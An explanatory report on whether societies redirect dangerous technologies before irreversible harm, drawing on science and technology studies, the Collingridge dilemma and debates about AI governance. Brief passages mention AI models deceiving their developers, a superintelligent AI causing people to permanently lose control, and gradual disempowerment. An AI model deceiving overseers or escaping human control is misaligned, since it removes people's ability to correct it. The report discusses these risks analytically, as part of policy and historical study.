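# Do societies redirect dangerous technologies in time? The historical record and the case of AI

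## How technology and society shape each other

Mutual shaping is the process in which a society's choices shape a technology while the technology changes that society. Historians and sociologists developed the idea mainly between the 1970s and the 1990s, in what became the field of science and technology studies. They were arguing against technological determinism, the older and more popular view that technology develops largely by its own logic and society has to follow. The dispute matters for dangerous technologies because some writers conclude from mutual shaping that societies will correct such technologies before the harm becomes permanent. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the historians and sociologists found.

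### Technological determinism

MacKenzie and Wajcman's *Introductory essay* (1999), which opens their reader on the social shaping of technology, distinguishes two claims of technological determinism that are usually made together. The first, a theory of technology, is that technical change comes from outside society, either following scientific discovery or developing on its own. The second, a theory of society, is that this change then produces social effects. Popular talk of a computer revolution tends to combine the two by claiming that chips improve on a schedule close to a law of nature and that everybody's life changes as a result.

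Technological determinism has a strong and a weak form. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, defines the strong form as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and determines social change. The weak form accepts that society also shapes technology but holds that technical momentum has the greater influence. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, called the strong form naive. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist.

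In a famous example from the historian Lynn White, a mounted warrior without stirrups risked falling off if he lunged too hard with a spear. The stirrup held horse and rider together as one fighting unit. But this way of fighting needed armour, warhorses and long training, and White argued that Frankish society reorganised itself around an elite of landed warriors to sustain it. MacKenzie and Wajcman read the story as a parable about how a technology's effects depend on the society that adopts it. The stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, and it had this effect among the Franks only alongside other conditions, such as a decline in trade that left land as the one reliable source of wealth.

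They accept that technology has social effects. In their view, determinism addresses a good question about society but gives too simple an answer, and its serious mistake is in its theory of technology. They also explain why technical change so often feels unstoppable. A firm in a competitive market must keep improving its technology to survive, and a state that fears defeat in war cannot let its rivals get ahead. The pressure is real, but it comes from markets and military rivalry, which are social arrangements.

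Much of the evidence against determinism came from comparing places that had the same technical knowledge but built different things with it. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Thomas Hughes (1991) writes that by 1980 historians of technology had stopped describing engineers as if they worked in isolation and then released their inventions on everyone else. Hughes studied electric power. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single, cheap electricity supply from a few large stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations, ten different frequencies and 24 voltage levels for distribution alone, so a Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast and another to light the office.

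Hughes found the cause in Parliament. From 1882 it had passed laws that kept electricity supply inside the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties, because a local government could not regulate or acquire a system that ran past its borders. He did not find the worse generators or weaker science that a determinist would look for. British physics was strong, and painstaking engineers had designed the stations well.

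MacKenzie and Wajcman take another case from Hughes's work. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben moved from synthetic ammonia to synthetic wood alcohol and then to petrol from coal, a sequence that seems to follow from technical logic alone. The American firm Du Pont also took up ammonia and wood alcohol but stopped there. Unlike I. G. Farben, it had no backing from a state that wanted independence from foreign raw materials in wartime.

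### The bicycle

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker turned this kind of evidence into a method, which they called the social construction of technology. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, historians of technology can't say that a design won because it worked best. People at the time disagreed about what "working" meant, and historians have to explain how those people came to agree. Pinch and Bijker's main technical example was the bicycle.

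The leading bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeler, or Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals drove the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, and makers built the wheel as large as the rider's legs allowed. The rider sat high and almost over the axle, so a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars.

Young athletic men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women, older men and people who wanted to tour the countryside found it dangerous, and women also had to contend with long skirts and public disapproval. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later chapter on the method, adds producers and anti-cyclists, who were hostile to bicycles. Pinch and Bijker call each of these a relevant social group, meaning a set of people who share one understanding of an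 artefact. They use the term interpretive flexibility for disagreement between groups, such as whether the high-wheeler's height made it a good or bad bicycle.

Makers responded to the complaints by building tricycles, high-wheelers with the saddle set further back, machines with the small wheel in front, and low machines in which a chain drove the rear wheel. The design of the "safety bicycle" took nineteen years to settle, according to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993). By 1898 the word "bicycle" meant a machine with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres.

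John Boyd Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, which bothered riders of low-wheeled bicycles. Many people thought it ugly and impractical, and racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, saw no use for it. Then riders on air tyres started winning races. In Pinch and Bijker's account, racing cyclists took up the tyre for speed rather than comfort, and the low-wheeled bicycles fitted with it replaced high-wheelers in racing.

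In their terms, closure occurs when the groups involved stop seeing a problem and design work ceases. The tyre reached closure by redefinition, surviving as the answer to a different problem from the one Dunlop had in mind. Closure can also be rhetorical, when somebody declares the problem solved. An advertisement for the Facile, a somewhat lower high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers of the day knew that its rider still sat too high and too far forward. A group could therefore stop worrying about a danger that remained. The high-wheeler was plainly dangerous from the beginning, but a safer machine took some two decades to replace it, and succeeded in good part because it was also faster.

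Critics have accepted the main finding but objected to what it leaves out. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, agree that whatever design emerges "could have been different". They object that the method treats all groups as equal participants, and so never explains why one of them prevails. Patents, money and law give some groups more say than others. A group that has no part in the design process may also be missing from the documents historians use to identify the groups involved. MacKenzie and Wajcman also raise this problem and admit they cannot solve it.

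### Co-production and technological momentum

Early studies of this kind mostly examined how society shapes technology. MacKenzie and Wajcman concede this about the first edition of their own reader, and by 1999 they describe technology and society as "mutually constitutive". Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science, law and technology, set out the fullest version of the two-way view in *States of Knowledge* (2004). In what she calls co-production, people make knowledge, technology and social order together, and each supports the others. Including knowledge in this account means that even the facts about a technology's performance or risks take shape inside the institutions that have a stake in them.

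Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance fits the idea that technology and society shape each other. As Hughes summarises it, Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued maximum accuracy partly because it was good at achieving it, while other laboratories and firms put reliability and cost first. The parties also negotiated over what "accuracy" should mean. As missiles grew more accurate, military planners changed how they planned to use them. It would be hard to say whether the measurement, the weapon or the strategy came first.

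Jasanoff has also criticised what she calls the law-lag narrative, in which technology advances and law falls behind. In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, Doezema and Frahm (2023) apply this criticism to AI. Since at least 2017, governments have funded AI research, written national strategies to speed its adoption and, in some countries, given AI companies tax breaks, so they helped create the technology that commentators now describe them as trying to catch up with. This history is accurate, but it doesn't show how well those governments can restrain AI, and a state that is relying on a technology for its economic future may be slow to want to restrain it.

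In *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany, Hughes developed the concept of technological momentum, which holds that technical systems become harder to redirect as they grow, just as a moving body with more mass is harder to turn. Inventors, financiers and legislators can still change a young system. As it grows, it takes on power stations, companies, trained engineers, university departments, regulators and millions of customers, most of whom have some reason to keep it on its current course. On this account, the constructivists are largely right about young systems, while the determinists have a stronger case about old ones.

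Momentum is a matter of degree, and Hughes did not think that mature systems run themselves. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) stresses that, in Hughes's history, individuals and local groups have considerable room to influence events at every stage. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg similarly writes that technology depends on human choices, but that people are clearly not free to make whatever they please. The concept of momentum is closely related to lock-in and to the Collingridge dilemma, according to which a technology is easy to change only while its effects are still unknown.

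Some constructivists dispute the idea that early choices count for more. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, argues that no stage of a technology's development is privileged for democratic control, and that people can always reopen a settled design "provided that enough work is done". This is closer to Hughes's view than it sounds, because Hughes thought that the work needed to change a system grew with the system. For anyone worried about a particular danger, the only question may be how much work the change would take.

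### What this research establishes

The case studies show that technologies could have developed differently, and that social choices decided between the options. Physical reality still limited those options. MacKenzie and Wajcman remark that bridges built to one nineteenth-century patent sometimes collapsed, whatever anyone believed about them. But within those limits, there was more than one workable way to supply electricity, design a bicycle, or develop industrial chemistry.

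These choices were not necessarily wise or made in time. London's patchwork of supply systems was a social choice, and it left Londoners with expensive electricity. The move to synthetic petrol was also a social choice. It bound I. G. Farben ever more closely to the Nazi state, and twenty-three of its executives were tried at Nuremberg.

Most scholars in the field never claimed that societies automatically steer technology well. Aibar, who was defending constructivism, writes that closure is usually not the product of democratic agreement, because the groups differ in power and resources. MacKenzie and Wajcman want societies to shape technology actively, and they complain that determinist thinking keeps the subject out of politics. They would have little reason to complain if they believed that good steering happened by itself. They also warn that a technology's wider effects are very hard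 to discover in advance.

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Langdon Winner objected that constructivists explained why one design beat another but almost entirely ignored how the winning design affected people's lives. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Zachary, 2026) approvingly quotes a later essay in which Winner granted that constructivist concepts were useful for reconstructing past choices but found them "distinctly impotent" for illuminating present ones. Zachary, a historian, adds that politicians and engineers still talk about AI as a force to which people must adapt, decades after academic specialists dropped that view. Aibar replies to Winner that if some groups without technical training have shaped technologies, nothing in principle stops other groups from doing the same. This is a fair reply to a determinist,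 but it shows only that intervention is possible, not that it is likely or prompt.

### Four terms from AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, for instance by browsing the web or by writing and running code.

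## The argument that societies correct dangerous technologies

Historians of technology mostly stop at the finding that technologies could have turned out differently. Some writers on AI go further and expect societies to redirect a dangerous technology before it does permanent damage. They seldom set out the reasoning step by step, and none of the writers discussed here defends every step. Put together, it has five premises:

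1. Social choices shape technologies.
2. People whom a technology threatens notice the danger and organise against it.
3. Their reaction usually redirects the technology.
4. The redirection takes effect before irreversible harm.
5. The same holds for AI.

If all five premises are true, societies will redirect dangerous AI in time. Redirection is any change that people make, because of a technology's dangers, to how they build, use or spread it, including stopping it altogether. Irreversible harm is damage that nobody can realistically undo within a human lifetime.

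Decades of case studies support premise 1. Premise 4 gets the least argument, although the conclusion depends on it. People in a society could shape their technologies, notice a danger, protest and win strict new rules, and the society could still be ruined because the rules took effect ten years after the damage became permanent. The first three premises would all be true of that society.

Premise 4 compares the response lag, which runs from the first credible warning until a response takes effect, with the time from that same warning until the harm becomes irreversible. The first three premises include no figure for either. The safety bicycle took about two decades to replace the high-wheeler, and riders got hurt in the meantime, but everyone else could still switch when the better machine arrived. Two decades might be far too long for a technology whose worst effects are permanent and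 reach everyone.

### Noticing the danger

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, defends a claim close to premise 2 by looking at predictions of disaster that did not come true. He argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a bad outcome. He calls this error sleepwalk bias because the forecasters imagine everybody sleepwalking into the catastrophe. His examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse, and the Y2K bug, a fault in how many computers stored dates that threatened to disrupt them at the start of 2000. He thinks that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe was possible and people stopped it.

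He offers two explanations for the bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Forecasters also often fail to distinguish between predicting that something will happen and warning that it will happen unless somebody acts. A flat prediction of disaster may even do more good than a conditional warning, which frightens nobody because everyone knows that somebody will act. If the flat prediction then spurs people to prevent the disaster, it turns out to be wrong.

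Schubert claims only a tendency. When readers challenged him, he replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but less often on average than others expect. He also distanced himself from the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters it can see coming. Readers offered cases against his view. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, the *Titanic* sailed with too few lifeboats, and traders before the 2008 financial crisis trusted the authorities to keep recessions under control.

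One reader said that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions, which would be hard to gather. Schubert's list and his readers' lists are all hand-picked, so they cannot show how common the bias is. Schubert also saw a practical risk in his own argument, because optimistic predictions can prove false by persuading people to relax, just as pessimistic ones can by prompting people to act.

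Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, made a stronger and more specific argument in November 2023. He objected that many stories of AI catastrophe rest on the assumption, usually unstated, that the public and politicians will pay no attention until it is too late. By that month, while AI was still doing little harm, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international AI safety summit, and prominent AI scientists had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction.

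Barnett expected regulation to grow stricter as AI grew more capable, for three reasons. People think ahead and often listen to experts. AI's abilities would improve visibly over years, so researchers could demonstrate and study failures. And ordinary people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent probability that the United States would, before 2035, adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

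President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Its revocation weakens it as evidence, because although the order showed that a government could notice the danger early, an early response may not survive an election. The revocation doesn't refute Barnett's forecast, which runs to 2035, and an executive order is among the easiest measures for a new president to undo.

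Barnett worried more about bad regulation than about no regulation. He pointed to the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to get around digital locks on copyrighted works, in some cases even when doing so infringed no copyright. Some critics think the rule discouraged research on computer security. A society can therefore recognize a problem and still write a law that fails to address it, which is a difficulty for premise 3 even if Barnett is right about premise 2.

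Schubert himself supplied the most useful objection to premise 2. In an addition to his essay, he listed five conditions under which sleepwalking becomes more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- They can't tell whether it will happen, or can't easily observe it. He gives the financial crisis as an example and, possibly, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.
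- They can see it coming, but voters in particular have more immediate concerns, as with climate change.
- Conflict keeps them from acting together, as in 1914, or each party leaves the costly work to the others, as again with climate change.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than they first thought.

Speed, uncertainty and distraction stop people from seeing a disaster in time. Conflict and technical difficulty can keep people from preventing a disaster they foresee, so they also count against premise 3. Schubert suspects that forecasters pay too little attention to these differences and predict much the same amount of sleepwalking for every danger. The Y2K bug had a known cause and deadline, so success against it is weak evidence about a danger whose cause and date experts dispute.

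### Reacting before the technology arrives

People could keep up with even a very fast technology if they started reacting early enough. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this may happen with AI. Writers on AI often discuss a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI would abruptly transform society, perhaps because it had begun to improve itself. Jedlička proposes the term social singularity for an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. The social change could come first and alter or prevent the event people feared.

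Jedlička's argument builds on an old sociological idea, that people respond to their understanding of a situation, which may be wrong. If a bank's customers believe that it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička expects that predictions about AI could have similar effects, and that the prediction of a technological singularity could be self-defeating in the way Schubert describes, by mobilising people to prevent it.

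For Jedlička, a social singularity would require a reaction strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI, how people use it, or how governments control it. Protest, public backlash or slow regulation would not be enough. He sees precursors in today's hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the Writers Guild of America's demands in 2023 for rules on the use of AI in film and television writing. But he grants that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

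He leaves open whether the reaction will prevent the technological singularity or people will ignore the warnings and the pessimists will turn out to be right. Expecting powerful AI can also make people build it faster, since a government that expects a breakthrough may want to have it first. So an early reaction gives people more time, but some may use it to speed up the technology.

### From reaction to redirection

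More broadly, Jedlička objects that many forecasters model AI in detail but treat society as passive. In the scenarios he criticises, each development makes the next one worse, and nothing counteracts this. He wants forecasters to include corrective feedback, this report's term for a reaction to harm or feared harm that reduces the danger. He describes several social mechanisms that might produce such feedback, by which he means recurring processes through which people and institutions affect how a technology spreads and what it does.

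One way societies correct dangerous technologies is by mobilising against them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to provoke organised resistance too, and notes that many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. But mobilisation also leads a technology's supporters to organise. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI could form a wealthy bloc that defends it against those who have lost work or independence.

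Another is path dependence, in which earlier decisions narrow the later ones. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight between railway companies over the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. A single political decision can therefore set the course of a technology for generations. But once companies have laid the track, a bad choice is as hard to reverse as a good one.

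Jedlička also expects countries to respond to AI differently. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has leaned towards voluntary standards. Personal relationships with AI could divide people further. Some users will grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it, a response psychologists call reactance.

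These mechanisms support Jedlička's main conclusion, that AI's future is likely to branch rather than follow a smooth line, but they support premise 3 much less. Attachment, path dependence and a pro-AI bloc would all help to keep a dangerous technology on its course. Jedlička writes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt against AI could strengthen the existing order for decades. He shows that people are likely to react, but he does not try to estimate how often they win.

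#### Competition between societies

Even a society that agrees to redirect a dangerous technology must reckon with competition from other societies. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 that such competition explains why technology can look unstoppable even though people make every decision about it. His theory, which he called military–economic adaptationism, challenges both premise 1 and premise 3. He explained it in plainer terms in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes long conversations about AI.

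When a new technology appears, each society is at first free to ignore it or use it as it likes. Then one society becomes richer or stronger by using it, and its neighbours must either adopt it too or gradually lose trade, resources or territory to that society. Eventually, most of the societies that still have influence are ones that adopted the technology, so it seems to have been inevitable, even though no society had to adopt it when it first appeared.

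This pressure can work without a war, because leaders can see what would follow if they fell behind and adopt the technology before anyone attacks. In the records of a particular ministry or firm, their decision may look like a belief in progress or national greatness. Dafoe thinks this is why historians who work close up miss the pressure. He observes that scholars find more constraint as they study longer periods and larger regions, and more individuals, ideas and free choices as they study events more closely.

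Dafoe explains the difference with an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers study how wind ripples the water, and others throw in rocks and measure the splash. Another researcher claims that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others have never seen the Moon touch the water and find the claim absurd. Yet the tides are real, and studying ripples would never reveal them. He thinks both kinds of historian can be right about the scale they study.

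Hughes traced London's patchwork of local electricity systems to a political choice. According to Dafoe, these systems lasted until their cost became excessive, and Britain then replaced them with a national grid. The British were able to choose local systems, but keeping them became more expensive every year.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. In his telling, the country lost the technology for roughly two centuries. Villagers in fact went on using matchlock guns against wild boar, but Japan did fall far behind in weapons. This was safe only until a stronger power took an interest. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After some fifteen years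 of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

The Japanese had this freedom largely because they lived on islands. A people on the open steppe of Central Asia could hardly have neglected its guns for two centuries. Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although he thinks that fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments. His theory applies most strongly to technologies that give their users an advantage over others. A country loses little by giving up a dangerous product that has cheap substitutes, but if it gives up a source of wealth or military power, it may need its rivals to do the same. Premise 3 then depends on an agreement between them.

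#### The reply that people still choose

The military historian Alex Roland has long argued that people decide what becomes of an invention. In his essay *War and Technology*, whose argument he later developed in a book of the same title, Roland (2009) borrows the historian Lynn White's metaphor that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Roland adds that somebody also had to decide to open the door, so people make one choice when they invent a technology and another when they adopt it.

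Roland gives the example of air power between the world wars. Britain and the United States, separated from continental Europe by water, developed strategic bombers that could carry a war overseas. The main continental powers concentrated on fighter aircraft to control the sky above nearby battlefields. All had access to the same basic invention, and each adapted it to its own position. In a later article, *Is military technology deterministic?*, Roland (2020) concludes that "nothing in human behavior is deterministic".

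Dafoe answers the metaphor by saying that technology may only open the door, but "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Roland's own history gives this some support. He writes that when the war chariot reached the eastern Mediterranean in the eighteenth century BCE, states either adopted it or dropped out of wars with other states. At Kadesh in 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and Hittites committed an estimated 5,000 chariots between them. Within a century the chariot had lost its dominance, for reasons that historians still dispute. Roland takes its fall as proof that no weapon stays dominant forever, but by then states had spent about five centuries with little choice but to pay for chariots.

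Roland also accepts that those who develop weapons and those who buy them can form a system that sustains itself. The participants may end up with an outcome that they would never have chosen and that does not serve their interests. Like MacKenzie and Wajcman, he attributes this to politics and economics rather than to the technology. But for people living with a dangerous weapon, it may make little difference whether the technology or the arms race keeps it in service.

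The air-power and chariot examples both concern how people used an invention. Technologies that people left undeveloped are a harder test of Dafoe's theory. In 1961 the United States cancelled its programme to build a nuclear-powered bomber. Three years later it cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile whose engine had run successfully on the ground. The missile would have left radioactive exhaust along its flight path, and ballistic missiles could already reach the same targets. The United States did choose not to pursue technologies that were open to it, but it gave up little because it had another way to do the job.

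Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, finds a wider variety of technological paths in the more distant past. *No True Scotland* (Maas 2026) argues that scholars are too quick to dismiss premodern societies when they ask how many paths technology could take. Cahokia, a Native American city near the Mississippi, became the centre of a complex and powerful society that had no writing system. Maas accepts that competition matters in the history of technology, but warns that judging by competitive success can introduce survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted. States with the supposedly superior package of technologies sometimes fell to rivals that lacked it, as several did around the end of the Bronze Age.

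Roland and Maas are right that competition has never left societies with only one path, which is enough to support premise 1. Premise 3 needs more support, because a society that can refuse a technology may still lose too much by doing so. The examples suggest that refusal lasts when the technology offers little advantage, when there is a substitute for it, or when distance keeps rivals away. Many governments now believe that AI will bring them both wealth and military strength, so the first condition does not hold for AI, and the others probably don't either.

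### Before irreversible harm

Anyone defending premise 4 has to give some reason why a danger will develop more slowly than the response to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer one in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

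Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast research advances. Companies still have to turn new methods into products, and workers and organisations have to change their habits before those products have much effect. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the risks, like the benefits, come mainly from this later stage. If so, institutions will have years to notice problems and deal with them. They also have a reason to accept premise 5, because they expect AI to behave much as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

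They consider this the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and write that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. A median forecast leaves a lot of room for worse outcomes, so someone could accept theirs completely and still think the chance of a faster, permanent disaster was unacceptably high.

As an example of institutions catching up, they give the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within an afternoon. Automated high-speed trading probably played a part, and regulators brought in new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply. This is a case of redirection, but the regulators acted after the crash, which was soon enough only because the market had already recovered. The case therefore supports premise 3 but doesn't test premise 4.

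In November 2026, as they launched a research organisation called STABL, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They criticise AI company leaders who assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will overcome every obstacle, and they find the same assumption among some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also reject the opposite habit of treating today's professions and regulations as fixed, so that technology must adapt to them.

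The 2025 essay held that keeping AI under control "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". In the restatement a year later, Kapoor and colleagues write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform to keep serving its purpose. They also want resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central, and they call it the most neglected of the defences against AI. These positions are compatible because controlling a technology and adapting to it are different tasks. But a society does not automatically get an outcome that depends on reforming institutions and building up a neglected defence.

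Barnett similarly assumed that AI would improve continuously and noticeably over years, so that people would see failures in weaker systems before they faced the strongest ones. Without that assumption, his argument for regulation is much less reassuring, because a government might be just as alarmed and willing to act but have no chance to learn from smaller mistakes.

Jedlička criticizes the catastrophe scenarios, but he also has doubts about premise 4. He thinks that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns that "we should not succumb to survivorship bias". An AI more intelligent than people might disrupt the processes through which societies have recovered before, and people could permanently lose control of it even after a period of peaceful coexistence. He uses his historical cases to help think about AI and does not claim that AI will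 repeat them, so he gives premise 5 only limited support.

His own example of a late discovery is the burning of fossil fuels. Most people understood its effect on the climate only after whole economies had come to depend on these fuels. He writes that the mechanisms he describes could take years or decades to redirect AI, and that social upheavals are notoriously hard to predict, often even for the people taking part.

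## What it means to respond in time

A response comes in time if it takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible. That moment is fairly easy to date for some harms and almost impossible to date for others, because harms become irreversible in different ways.

### Kinds of irreversible harm

Some harm is irreversible over a human lifetime, even though later generations might see it repaired. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to the costs and benefits of environmental policy, gives the example of farmers who clear an ancient forest. A new forest may eventually grow there and look much the same, although its ecology will differ, but nobody alive when the trees were cut will live to see it.

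Deaths and many injuries can't be reversed. The drug thalidomide caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). Those injuries were permanent, but the drug injured no more babies once pregnant women stopped taking it.

A persistent pollutant keeps doing harm after people stop releasing it. Lead from petrol, pottery and paint remains in soil and house dust, according to a European Environment Agency history of leaded petrol, and no level of it appears to be harmless to a child's developing brain. A ban keeps the stock of lead from growing, but children are still exposed to what is already there.

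Once released, organisms can reproduce and people can teach a technique to others, so both organisms and knowledge can spread without further help from whoever released them. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, noted that gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200 and that enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. No regulator could easily take that ability back, and publishing an AI model's weights is just as hard to reverse.

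Economic lock-in occurs when investment, habit and dependence make a technology very costly to change. It is usually reversible in principle, and Britain did eventually replace London's patchwork of electricity systems. Lock-in is an irreversible harm only if replacing the technology would take longer than a lifetime or cost more than any society would pay. More often it worsens other harms by keeping the technology that causes them in use.

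People can also lose the political power to correct their other mistakes through elections, courts, strikes and a free press. Spaniards had no free national election between February 1936 and June 1977. They eventually recovered the vote, but for four decades they could not use it to stop anything else. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people could lose influence over institutions without a coup or civil war, as AI replaces them in the work those institutions depend on.

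Most irreversible harms are bounded. They are permanent for the victims, but other people can learn from them. Eguiluz and colleagues put the odds of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 for an American or Canadian flight in 1959, and at 1 in 29 million for flights in the United States and the European Union in recent years. A crash killed at most the people on board and some on the ground, and investigators could use the wreckage to make later flights safer.

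Some harms, most obviously human extinction, would end the chance to learn from them. A permanent loss of political power would have much the same result, because people might understand their mistake but have no way to correct it.

Past experience is a poor guide to such dangers. Parson describes how a few experts feared that new particle accelerators might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Other experts thought this extremely unlikely or impossible, the experiments went ahead, and nothing happened. Parson points out that either good risk assessment or luck could explain this record. We also could not have observed a different one, because nobody would have survived if the fear had been right.

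### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why timing is so difficult in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to both know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough about the effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he writes, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

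His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the dependence on oil. Seventy years later everyone could see these effects, but whole economies relied on cars. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. This is a large part of what other writers call lock-in.

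Planners can entrench a technology without intending to. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, electricity planners who fear shortages forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Customers then use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast appear correct. He also thought competition between firms or states narrows the options, because rivals concentrate on improving the technology they all expect to matter and stop exploring alternatives.

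Collingridge proposed making decisions that people can easily correct, because he did not believe that better forecasting would solve the problem. If such a decision turns out to be a mistake, people discover it quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can correct it at little expense. He called the expense of correcting it the control cost.

He identified several signs that a technology will be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the space shuttle. A country with a hundred small power stations can close a few that have a faulty design, but if it has only three giant ones, closing any of them may cause blackouts. Small units, however, lack economies of scale.

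The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki recommends a modern version of this remedy, which it calls experimental governance. Regulators and developers would start working together early, meet often, and keep testing and revising the technology and its rules.

#### Is the dilemma always this severe?

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that Collingridge's remedy of making technologies correctable requires the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Making a technology correctable costs money, and its developers have to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew they would need to. Croy thinks that foresight comes in degrees. A forecaster in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. Croy would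 make sure that some designs under development were easy to correct, without insisting on it for all.

Parson compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that it is much more severe in some cases than in others. Regulators can anticipate the danger when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine, for instance, still burns fuel, and chemists already understand exhaust gases. Rare accidents in nuclear power and aviation are harder to predict, but a limited number of competent organisations run these systems, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

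The slowest and most bitter disputes began when scientists discovered that something already in wide use was causing harm in a previously unknown way. One of Parson's examples is the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. He expects an unfamiliar cause of harm to be a better predictor of delay than an unfamiliar technology. He also thinks control is harder when the danger depends mainly on how people choose to use a technology, or when a single name covers many different technologies, as with AI.

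Other critics question how the dilemma is framed. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) argue that it rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power that no longer hold well. They also note that Collingridge is vague about what counts as early or late. Eguiluz and colleagues write that the dilemma is "not a static, universal constant" because it results from human decisions and institutions, which people can change.

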